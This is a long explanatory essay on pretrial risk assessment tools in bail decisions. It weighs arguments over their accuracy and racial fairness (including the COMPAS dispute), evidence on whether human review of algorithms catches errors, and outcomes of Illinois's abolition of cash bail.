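In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform organisation that had supported risk tools, called for their abolition. In response, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) defended the tools in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, disputing claims that they are inaccurate, racially biased and likely to increase detention. The paper is based on an open letter that 19 other researchers endorsed.

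Desmarais and colleagues mainly argue that courts would still predict risk if the tools were abolished. State laws and bail schedules would still require judges to consider things like the charge, the criminal record and past missed hearings, and judges would have to do this without a tool, usually in a few minutes. They think it's fair to compare a tool with a judge working this way, and that a tool doesn't need to be perfect to be an improvement. They also think a biased formula is easier to fix than a biased person.

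Some proponents of risk scores make fairly modest proposals. They want courts to presume release before trial and to use scores to separate the large group of lower-risk defendants from the small group at higher risk. Most released defendants return to court without a new arrest, and typically fewer than 1% to 3% are arrested for a violent crime. These proponents say defendants should be able to see and challenge their scores, and researchers should test the tools regularly, including for differences between racial groups. They also say the score should never be the only basis for a decision or replace the judge.

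This leaves judges free to ignore the tool, whereas the simulated gains in New York came from following it in every case. Desmarais and colleagues acknowledge that some places introduced a tool without reducing their jail populations, often because many judges were unwilling to release people regardless of their score.

A court could give the score more weight and still keep the judge. It could release people with low scores by default, unless a judge steps in to detain them, and require judges to give written reasons for departing from a recommendation. The release default would achieve only part of the gain in the New York simulation, where the algorithm kept crime at the same level by jailing some high-risk people whom judges had released. A rule that only releases more people would probably lead to at least a few more missed hearings.

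Written reasons would show whether a judge departed from the recommendation because of something the score leaves out, such as a hospital stay, or because of a criminal record the score had already counted. Writing them would also take time, which might discourage a busy judge from departing even when she was right. A court that mainly wanted to jail fewer people could ask for reasons only when a judge was harsher than the recommendation.

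## The case that human review is a false safeguard

Many people who want courts to give risk scores more weight would still leave the final decision to a judge. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the University of Michigan researcher Ben Green thinks governments promise human review without checking that it works. He argues that reviewers mostly can't catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that the promise of review helps agencies adopt tools they should have rejected.

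### What the policies ask for

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten were manuals, policies and court rulings about American risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Many of these also let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision. Another fourteen stress that the person making the decision must keep discretion. These fourteen include all ten documents on American risk tools, among them a statement by Arnold Ventures that judges don't have to follow the PSA.

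The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight. None defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information herself.

### Whether reviewers can do it

A ban on solely automated decisions does little for a bail defendant, because a judge already signs the order. An agency can also easily comply with the ban by having someone approve every recommendation. The right to ask for a review afterwards helps only people who know about it.

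Discretion gives the reviewer a real choice, but Green thinks most people use it badly. The research he reviews found that people often follow bad automated advice and reject good advice. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges reject advice from risk tools more readily, but often to detain people whom the tool would have released. More recently, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments that wrong advice from a supposed AI system swayed people's judgments of mock defendants.

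Green also doubts that "meaningful" oversight would work. Judges can already overrule the PSA. Studies have found that explaining an algorithm's output doesn't help people use it better, and sometimes makes them trust it more when it is wrong. Risk scores also seem to make people give risk more weight than other considerations, without realizing it. A judge who sees a risk score of 5 beside a single mother's name might therefore think less about what jail would do to her children.

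He also thinks the job itself is unreasonable. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. That is harder than making a prediction.

This last argument is weaker when the reviewer knows something the algorithm doesn't. A commissioner who is worse than the PSA at predicting missed hearings may still know about our shoplifter's hospital stay. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He thinks the "vast majority" of the evidence points the other way, but much of it comes from tasks in which people had little or no extra information.

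### How a promise of review protects a flawed tool

Green's second objection is that the promise of human review lets agencies adopt tools that criticism might otherwise have stopped them from using. His main example is *Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS's accuracy and its effect on due process, but allowed judges to consider the score as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless".

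Green finds this circular. Judges have no reason to look at a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the court's doubts about COMPAS still apply. He thinks judges should not have been given the score until the court was satisfied with the tool's quality.

The court could reply that a score might change some sentences as one consideration among several, as a probation officer's opinion might, without deciding any of them alone. But this assumes that judges can give a doubtful score the right amount of weight, which Green denies in the first objection.

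Green makes a similar argument about overrides, which the makers of risk tools point to as a safeguard against bad predictions. If a tool needs frequent correction, he says, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He also objects to agencies that describe the same tool in conflicting ways. Austria's public employment service described its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but told critics it was only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

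### An experiment on trust and accuracy

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can change its answers, and whether their changes improve accuracy. They recruited 292 people in Switzerland, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. Participants predicted how American high-school students had ranked on a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject, and earned more money for closer predictions.

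Each participant made 20 predictions in four rounds. Before each round, they chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected human estimates that almost exactly matched the model's, and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to a group that had to accept the estimates. The other 184 could change them. People in the second group got the source they hadn't chosen 40% of the time, which let the researchers compare how well they corrected each source. They were no better at correcting the one they preferred.

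| | Had to accept the estimate | Could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in the predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

The people who could change the algorithm's estimates were more willing to use it and more confident in the results, but slightly less accurate. They changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't rubber-stamping, but they chose poorly which ones to change. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were furthest from the truth and 64% of the rest, and their adjustments to the worst estimates were smaller. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, concludes that a human in the loop is "not a silver bullet".

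The loss of accuracy was small, at 0.6 of a percentile. The participants also had no information that the model lacked. When an estimate was badly wrong, the student had probably done surprisingly well or badly for someone with that profile, and nothing on the screen would have shown this. A judge, however, can sometimes learn why a particular defendant doesn't fit the usual pattern.

The result on willingness is closer to Green's concern, but it describes people choosing a tool for their own use, while Green worries about legislators and the public. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports a growing number of studies in which the public, and people affected by AI decisions, felt more comfortable when a human was involved. It finds much less evidence that the human reduces the risks. A county could win support for a bail tool by promising that a judge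 will review every score, even if the review doesn't improve the decisions.

### Who takes the blame

Green also thinks human review lets the people who chose a system blame the people who operate it. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The software's vendors and the police chief blamed the officers for a poor investigation, and the chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors were responsible for its use in Detroit.

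In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares an operator in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator has limited control over the automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A self-driving Uber test car hit the woman as she walked her bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Uber's software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in Volvo safety features, which could have braked for her, were disabled whenever that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

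An Arizona prosecutor later decided that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

Vasquez was partly to blame for the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that its probable cause was her failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively, and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when the car drove itself. Even so, only Vasquez received a criminal penalty.

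A bail judge has much more control than a safety driver. She can reject any recommendation and has at least a few minutes to think about it, but she usually doesn't choose the tool or its thresholds. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after highly publicised accidents. In bail, the equivalent would be a violent crime by a released defendant. Since mistaken detentions stay hidden, a judge can expect blame only for mistaken releases, which gives her a reason to override the tool mainly to be harsher.

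A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it can be to hold a tool's maker responsible. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind the PSA after a man on pretrial release allegedly murdered her son. A court opinion in the case, excerpted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, noted that judges must consider the PSA but make the final decision. But Rodgers lost on appeal because Judge Krause (2020), in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, agreed with the lower court that the PSA is not a "product" under the state's product liability law. So the foundation might have won even if release had depended on the PSA alone.

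### Institutional oversight

Green wants agencies to prove the case for an algorithm before they use it. He calls this institutional oversight. He doesn't want governments to ban algorithms altogether or to let them decide without reviewers.

An agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm is appropriate. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be prohibited no matter how accurate the tool or how careful the reviewer. For other uses, Green asks how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders can inspect its code and data.

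| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

In the two cells marked "mainly or only people", people would decide alone unless rigorous research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. Bail seems to belong in the right-hand column, because Green notes that judges must balance considerations that pretrial tools leave out. Judges would therefore need this evidence before using even an excellent risk score.

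If the agency wanted people to work with the algorithm, it would have to test how well they did so. Green suggests starting with online experiments on members of the public, which are quick and harmless, and then testing the officials who would use the tool. The agency would go ahead only if the algorithm improved the officials' decisions and they could review its output as the policy required. It would also need a plan to keep monitoring the officials, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

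Finally, the agency would publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green bases this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology. They must submit a public report, which the council discusses at an open meeting before it votes.

A vote would make someone answerable for the tool, but it wouldn't necessarily protect defendants. New Jersey's automatic recommendations against release for certain gun charges followed a statute passed by elected legislators.

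### Replies to Green

Even if Green's evidence is right, weak review could be better than none, but only if reviewers don't introduce worse mistakes than they catch. A judge who catches only one mistaken conviction record in a hundred cases helps one defendant a great deal, but she could do more harm in the other 99. The Zurich participants made their predictions slightly worse overall.

The value of human review also depends on what we compare it with. In-Mind's article concludes that when an AI system outperforms people, adding a person usually makes its decisions less accurate, but people who use the system may do slightly better than people working alone. A judge with a risk score could therefore be less accurate than the score alone but more accurate than a judge without it. Even if Green is right that judges are a poor check on the tool, a county that has always relied on judges could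 still make more accurate decisions by giving them the score.

Green's burden of proof may also be unfair. An agency would have to show that its algorithm improves on what people do without it, but no court has to run experiments on its judges before they jail people. The unfairness arises when the evidence is missing or unclear, because unaided judges then keep making the decisions by default. If the New York simulation was even roughly right, some people would stay in jail while a court waited for proof. The best proof would probably come from a trial with real defendants, which a court can't run without starting to use the tool.

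Green could reply that a flawed formula can repeat one mistake in every courtroom in a state, while a bad judge affects only her own cases. He also points out that rejecting an algorithm still leaves other ways to reform a system and constrain officials' discretion.

Training might make reviewers better. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says agencies typically give the role either to subject experts or to people trained to detect AI failures. Judges know bail law, but they may need training to recognise when a score is wrong. Green calls the potential for improvement an open question. He thinks it's promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, but he says training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

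Courts could also test their reviewers by giving judges old cases with deliberate errors in some of the scores and counting how many they catch. Testing the judges' predictions would be harder because of the selective labels problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube et al., 2026) agrees that overseers can become scapegoats and calls for ways to evaluate whether oversight works, but warns that standard methods may not be good enough.

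In-Mind's article recommends first deciding what the reviewer is for. A judge who is bad at spotting wrong predictions might still be good at explaining a decision or hearing a defendant's objection, and a test of accuracy alone would not measure those skills.

Green's last argument is that some tools would be unjust even if training worked perfectly and judges followed every accurate score and rejected every inaccurate one. He says these tools entrench inequality or violate people's rights even when they are accurate. Better review would then make it harder for critics to persuade an agency to give up these tools.

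## The case against risk scores in pretrial detention

Civil rights groups had argued for years before Green's 2022 article that some tools are unjust however carefully judges use them. In July 2018 more than 100 groups signed a joint statement opposing risk scores as a replacement for money bail, according to The Crime Report's *Civil Rights Advocates Say Risk Assessment May 'Worsen Racial Disparities'* (2018). Within two years a group of academics and a leading bail reform organisation had also opposed the scores.

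### What the opponents asked for

The signatories of the 2018 statement wanted officials to make fewer arrests, end money bail and severely restrict detention before trial, all without risk scores. They also set conditions for places that kept using the scores, according to The Leadership Conference's *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. The campaigner Hannah Sassaman demanded proof that the tools were sending more people home and reducing racial disparities.

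In *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, Barabas, Benjamin and other academics (2019) wrote that the technical problems "cannot be resolved" and recommended other reforms. On June 30, 2019, they sent the statement, with 18 signatures, to an Illinois Supreme Court commission that was reviewing the state's bail system. It had 27 signatures by the time Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) announced it in July.

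On February 7, 2020, the Pretrial Justice Institute withdrew its earlier support for pretrial risk assessment tools, writing in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* that they could "no longer be a part of our solution". The institute had always opposed using scores to decide whom to jail. It now also opposed using them to choose restrictions on released people, such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring.

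Other reformers disagreed. In the same month, NAPSA (2020), the national association of pretrial services agencies, published new standards that rejected money bail but recommended risk tools.

### What the scores measure

Barabas and colleagues argue that a bail judge should be concerned with whether a defendant will seriously harm someone or flee, and that risk tools measure neither. Colorado's tool, for example, defined a risk to public safety as any new criminal filing, including those for traffic stops and municipal offences. Missing a hearing is also different from fleeing, because a text message might be enough to bring in someone who forgot the date but wouldn't stop someone planning to leave the state.

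Arrests are also a poor record of crime. Police make an arrest in fewer than half of reported violent crimes and fewer than a quarter of reported property crimes. They also arrest some people wrongly and don't arrest everyone at the same rate for the same conduct. Barabas and colleagues cite research on marijuana, which Black and white Americans use at similar rates. Black people were 83% more likely than white people to be arrested for it at age 22, and 235% more likely at 27. A formula based on such records will rate some people as riskier partly because the police watched them more closely.

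*Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, a reply on the legal news site Law360, disputes the claim that many tools rely on arrest records. The PSA mostly counts convictions, jail or prison sentences and missed hearings, not past arrests. But one of its scores predicts a new arrest, so policing still affects what that score means. The PSA also counts pending charges, so our shoplifter gets three points towards his new-arrest score for a case that no court has decided.

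This objection is strongest for minor offences, where the police have the most choice about whom to arrest. It is weaker for missed hearings, which courts record themselves, and probably for serious violence. Violence is hard to predict mainly because it is so rare.

### What a violence flag means

In Washington, D.C., courts release 94% of people accused of a crime, and the police arrest only about 2% of those people for a violent crime before trial. These figures come from *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* (2019), a New York Times opinion article by Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle. Desmarais and colleagues put the typical national rate of such arrests at no more than about 3%.

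The PSA's violence flag is meant to identify the people most likely to be arrested for a new violent crime before trial. In the data researchers used to build the tool, 8% of flagged people had such an arrest, compared with 2% of everyone else.

Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants and 3% of them, or 30 people, are later arrested for a violent crime. Barabas and colleagues don't report what share of defendants the PSA flagged, but we can calculate it for this example. If the arrest rate is 8% among flagged defendants and 2% among the rest, an overall rate of 3% means the tool flagged about one-sixth of them.

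| | New violent arrest | No new violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13 | 154 | 167 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 816 | 833 |
| **Total** | **30** | **970** | **1,000** |

If the court had jailed everyone the tool flagged, it would have prevented at most 13 arrests for violent crimes. It would also have jailed 154 people who would not have been arrested for one, more than eleven for each arrest prevented. The other 17 arrests for violent crimes would still have happened, because the tool had not flagged those people.

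Barabas and colleagues conclude that the most accurate tool would predict that nobody will be violent. That is true if the tool can only predict yes or no. But a tool can also estimate an 8% chance of violence, which would be about right for flagged people as a group.

They also claim that current tools can't distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. They cite research in which the plausible range for a single person's risk was as wide as 20% to 60%, so nearly everyone's ranges overlapped. The claim seems too strong, since flagged people in their own example were four times as likely to have a violent arrest. We can know a large group's arrest rate fairly precisely without knowing which of its members will be arrested.

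Their objection to the label is more convincing. A judge who sees a violence flag may not know that it means 8%, and may assume a much higher figure. An experiment tested risk labels such as "high" in a different setting, the confinement of people considered sexually violent predators. Participants guessed that people with the higher-risk labels would reoffend at more than double the true rate.

Risk labels can also mislead judges about who will miss hearings. The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund, which pays bail for people who can't afford it, found that New York City's tool had rated 88% of the fund's clients as moderate or high flight risks and not recommended their release. Yet 95% of the fund's clients came to every hearing. Even if everyone who missed a hearing had been rated moderate or high risk, about 94% of the clients with those ratings came to all of theirs. The fund's clients may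 not be typical of people with those ratings, though.

### Jailing one person for what a group might do

Even if the 8% figure were reliable, there would still be a moral problem. None of the 167 flagged people in the example has been convicted of the current charge, and a judge who jails one of them because of the flag is relying on what 13 of them will do. Civil Rights Corps, a legal organisation that supported the 2018 statement, says each person is owed an individualised hearing before losing his liberty. The ACLU of New Jersey asks whether a defendant can get the due process he is owed from an algorithm that uses nine facts.

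However, evidence about an individual also depends on generalisations. If a witness says that a defendant threatened her, the judge takes the threat seriously because people who make threats are more likely than others to do harm. But the defendant chose to make the threat and can dispute the witness's account, whereas he has no control over being 22, which raises his risk score.

In *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), the law professor Sandra Mayson argues that the state has no better reason to detain a defendant for being dangerous than to detain anyone else who is equally dangerous. Few people would let the police jail a man with no charges against him because he had an 8% chance of being arrested for a violent crime. If a man arrested for shoplifting is no more dangerous, it's hard to see why that arrest should justify jailing him for violence he might commit later.

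In its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, says it might be reasonable to release people automatically on the basis of a score. It would not let a court detain anyone that way without a prompt individual hearing.

### How a score can make detention easier to defend

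One judge told Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle that "you don't want to be the judge that releases someone" who then does something horrible. They think this fear leads judges to overestimate violence, and that risk scores then hide the mistake behind "a veneer of scientific objectivity". A judge who wanted to jail a defendant could point to his risk score instead of having to explain why she thought he was dangerous.

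A score can also protect a judge who releases someone. If the defendant then commits a terrible crime, the judge can say that his score was low. The Pretrial Justice Institute once hoped for a similar effect, expecting judges to release more people once they saw data showing that most return to court without a new arrest.

The institute later reported that some places released many more people after adopting a tool but many did not, and that racial disparities persisted in both groups. It credited the successes to local officials committed to jailing fewer people. Barabas and colleagues also found mixed results, and noted that places often introduced tools alongside other reforms. These findings give reason to doubt that a tool is enough to reduce detention, but they don't show that the tools increased it.

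### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about race and risk scores began in May 2016, when Angwin, Larson and colleagues published *Machine Bias* for the news organisation ProPublica. They compared defendants' COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with their new arrests over two years. COMPAS had labelled 45% of the Black defendants who were not arrested again as higher-risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had labelled 48% of white defendants as lower-risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

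The company behind COMPAS, then called Northpointe, replied that the scores were fair because they meant the same thing for both races. Black and white defendants labeled higher-risk were rearrested at similar rates, a property statisticians call calibration.

Both sides had described the data correctly. The two standards conflict whenever one group has a higher arrest rate than another and the tool makes mistakes. The table shows why with two invented groups.

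| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 250 |
| New arrests among those labelled high-risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| New arrests among those labelled low-risk | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| Labelled high-risk, among people with no new arrest | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
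| Labelled low-risk, among people with a new arrest | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Each label corresponds to the same rate of new arrests in both groups, so Northpointe would call the tool fair. ProPublica would call it unfair because, among people who would not have been arrested, those in Group A are more than twice as likely as those in Group B to be labelled high-risk. The tool labels a larger share of Group A high-risk because more of its members have new arrests, and 40% of the people labelled high-risk in each group are false positives.

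Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from a general formula:

False positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

*p* is the share of the group with a new arrest, *v* is the share of people labelled high-risk who had a new arrest, and *m* is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool labelled low-risk. For Group A, the formula gives a false positive rate of (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.75, or 33%. If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but a different *p*, their false positive rates will differ unless the tool makes no false positives. In Broward County, *p* was about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

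A court could equalize the false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for Group A. The high-risk label would then mean different things in the two groups, and the court would treat people with the same score differently because of their race.

A judge who sorts people into high and low risk faces the same conflict, so the formula alone is not a reason to prefer judges. Why the arrest rates differ matters more. Group A may have 100 more arrests because it commits more crime, in which case the labels reflect a real difference. But if the extra arrests happen because the police patrol its neighbourhoods more heavily, the tool can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how much crime Group A commits.

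Leaving race out of the formula doesn't prevent racial disparities in risk scores. Black defendants tend to be younger, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, so a tool that adds points for youth will add them to Black defendants' scores more often. Leaving out sex may lead a tool to overestimate women's risk because it treats them like men.

NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments* (2024) reviewed research on the tools and reported that most studies found no bias or disparities. How reassuring this is depends on how each study defined bias. A study that tested only calibration would have found nothing wrong with the labels in the table.

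### Whether judges would do better without scores

Desmarais and colleagues' point that judges would go on predicting risk without the tools also matters for racial inequality. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Mayson argues that if past arrests are racially unequal, predictions based on them will be too, whether a formula or a judge makes them. She thinks going back to judges' unaided predictions would leave the inequality in place and make it harder to see.

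If a formula's maker publishes it, researchers can at least test whether the scores mean the same thing for Black and white defendants, which they can't do with a judge's impressions. In *Just Algorithms* (2021), the law professor Christopher Slobogin argues that well-designed tools could help reduce incarceration. He would hold them to legal standards, including that they address the relevant legal question and are open to challenge.

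This is a good answer to anyone who wants judges to keep making the same decisions without a score. It works less well when the formula is secret, and Barabas and colleagues complain that defendants often can't inspect the tools. It also doesn't answer opponents who want fewer detention decisions to depend on prediction. The Pretrial Justice Institute would hold detention hearings only for a limited number of serious charges. Most defendants would go home without a risk estimate, but judges would still have to make predictions about the rest. Illinois has tried something similar.

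### Illinois since the end of cash bail

In April 2020, the Illinois commission that had received the academics' letter recommended detention only for people charged with specific violent offences, and only if prosecutors could show that no release conditions would make the risk manageable. Legislators then passed the Pretrial Fairness Act, which took effect on September 18, 2023, and made Illinois the first state to abolish cash bail completely.

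Everyone charged with a crime in Illinois is now eligible for release by default. To detain someone, prosecutors must file a petition, which the law usually allows only for certain charges. They must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant is dangerous or likely to flee, and that no lesser restriction would be enough (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*, 2025).

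Illinois law still allows risk scores. Under the state's Code of Criminal Procedure, judges may use a regularly validated tool to help them choose release conditions, but they may not deny release because of a score alone. Defence lawyers have a right to see the scoring system and can challenge the tool's validity. Illinois is therefore a test of a strong presumption of release, and only indirectly of getting rid of scores.

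Detention hearings have become more thorough. The median hearing in urban counties has grown from four minutes to 16, according to Loyola University Chicago's Center for Criminal Justice, which is evaluating the law (Hancock, 2024, *A year after end of cash bail*). Lawyers now spend more of that time on the strength of the evidence, and judges explain their decisions in more detail. Opponents of risk scores had asked for both changes, but the changes may be partly due to the law being new, since judges expected appeals.

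Prosecutors strongly influence who gets such a hearing. *The PFA at One Year* (Griffin, 2024) reports that they sought detention in 15% of eligible cases in one county and 95% in another. The place of arrest may therefore matter even more than it did when the shoplifter's recommendation depended on a county's matrix.

The law reduced jailing most clearly in the first days after an arrest. According to Loyola figures in the Daily Herald, the share of defendants still in jail three days after arrest fell from about 33% to 9% once the law took effect. Among defendants whose charges were eligible for detention, it fell from 61% to 33%.

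The total number of people in jail fell less, and some of the early drop didn't last. In the first year, jail populations fell by 14% in Cook County (which includes Chicago) and other urban counties, and by 25% in rural counties. By July 2025, the statewide pretrial jail population was only 7% below its level before the law, and Cook County's was about 2% above, according to Shaw Local's *Top Democrats say they would consider small changes to Illinois' SAFE-T Act* (2026).

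Olson and colleagues suspect that part of the rebound comes from people who break their release conditions. A judge can jail someone for up to 30 days for missing a hearing, and can sometimes revoke release even when the original charge would not have allowed detention. Our shoplifter would probably go home after his arrest in Illinois. But he already has an open case, so the new arrest could lead a judge to revoke his earlier release if both charges were serious enough.

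Meanwhile, the number of people under pretrial supervision grew by 33% statewide and by 138% in rural counties. The total number of people in jail or under supervision before trial was 17% higher than before the law. Olson and colleagues attribute much of this to a new state office that offers supervision in counties that previously had none, where judges used to choose between simple release and bail.

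Ending cash bail doesn't seem to have made people more likely to miss court. Hancock reports that the rate was about 17% before the law and 15% after it, which the Loyola researchers considered statistically similar. Griffin wrote more cautiously that month that the centre was still working on the question, but that warrants for missed hearings had not increased. Judges in one five-county circuit later issued such warrants at 8% of supervised defendants' hearings, according to NPR Illinois' *Central Illinois lawmaker joins calls to reform the Pretrial Fairness Act* (2026), but there is no comparable figure from before the law.

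After an earlier reform in Cook County, judges released 81% of felony defendants, up from 77%, and the share of released defendants who missed court rose from 17% to 20%. The share accused of a new crime stayed at about 17%, according to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Loyola study confirms that bail reforms increase equal justice*. In Kentucky, Albright (2025) found that automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences also increased missed hearings, by 3.3 percentage points, but did not significantly change new arrests.

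The evidence on new arrests in Illinois is less clear. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) reports that 94% of more than 177,000 people released in Cook County had no new charge for an offence against a person. That figure excludes other offences, such as theft, and the coalition gives no figure from before the law. Tabor and Kapoor's *Three things to know three years later* (2026) points to an increase in new charges in Cook County while crime was falling nationally. That could mean released defendants committed more crime, but it could also reflect more people on release or changes in how prosecutors charge.

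Overall crime in Illinois has fallen since 2023, though Griffin notes that it might have fallen further without the law. Two state agencies were supposed to publish data on rearrests and missed hearings. The Coalition to End Money Bond says they haven't, and two organisations have sued to obtain the data.

Ending cash bail also hasn't eliminated inequality. *Illinois ended cash bail. Who gets held before trial in 2026?* (O'Connor, 2026) describes continuing racial and economic disparities in Cook County, particularly among people charged with gun possession.

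Individual crimes have influenced the political debate more than any of these figures. In April 2026 prosecutors charged a man on electronic monitoring with murdering a Chicago police officer. A judge had refused to detain him in an earlier case, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Shooting of Chicago police officers sparks renewed debate over SAFE-T Act* (2026). A month before the shooting, one state legislator was proposing to reverse the law's presumption in domestic violence cases, so that defendants would have to prove they should not be detained.

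The federal government has also opposed such reforms. In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to list places that had substantially eliminated cash bail for crimes that threaten public safety. It told federal agencies to identify which funding for those places the government could suspend or end.

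## Whether reviewers notice when the machine is wrong

Illinois, like most places that use risk scores, leaves the final decision to a judge. This protects a defendant with a wrong score only if the judge notices the mistake.

Suppose a court has dismissed our shoplifter's pending charge, but the record the clerk used to score him doesn't show it. The mistake adds three points to his new-arrest total, enough to change Dane County's recommendation from a signature bond to cash bail. The commissioner could catch it by looking up the old case on the computer in front of him.

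Other mistakes are harder to see. If the man missed his hearing because he was in hospital, the commissioner will learn this only if someone tells him. And if every record is right but the man would have come to court anyway, the commissioner can't tell from the file that the prediction is wrong. Many experiments on automation bias involve mistakes like the dismissed charge, which people can catch by checking evidence they already have.

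### Missed warnings and wrong instructions

An error of omission happens when a machine gives no warning and the person relying on it misses the problem. A judge makes one if she sees no violence flag and so only skims the police statement. An error of commission happens when a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. A judge would make one by setting cash bail because of the dismissed charge.

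In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point on a map.

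Half of the students had an aid that told them when to respond and what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events that needed attention, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
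|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no warning (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| **All events (100)** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

(Some figures in the middle rows come from subtracting Skitka's other averages.)

Students without the aid almost never missed any of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed an average of 2.4. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. They could have avoided all these errors by looking at another part of the same screen.

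Even so, the students with the aid did better overall than those without it, because the aid was usually right. But they did hardly any better than the aid would have done alone. They handled 88.7 events correctly, compared with 88 if the simulator had carried out the aid's instructions automatically. The students made up for between five and six of the aid's twelve failures, but mishandled about five of the events it had got right. If judges behaved the same way, a county could benefit from giving them a risk tool but gain almost nothing from having them check it.

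### Why people don't check

The students underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but on average they thought it announced about 81%.

In another of Skitka's experiments, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, and each time the researchers told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They usually followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and deciding to believe the computer.

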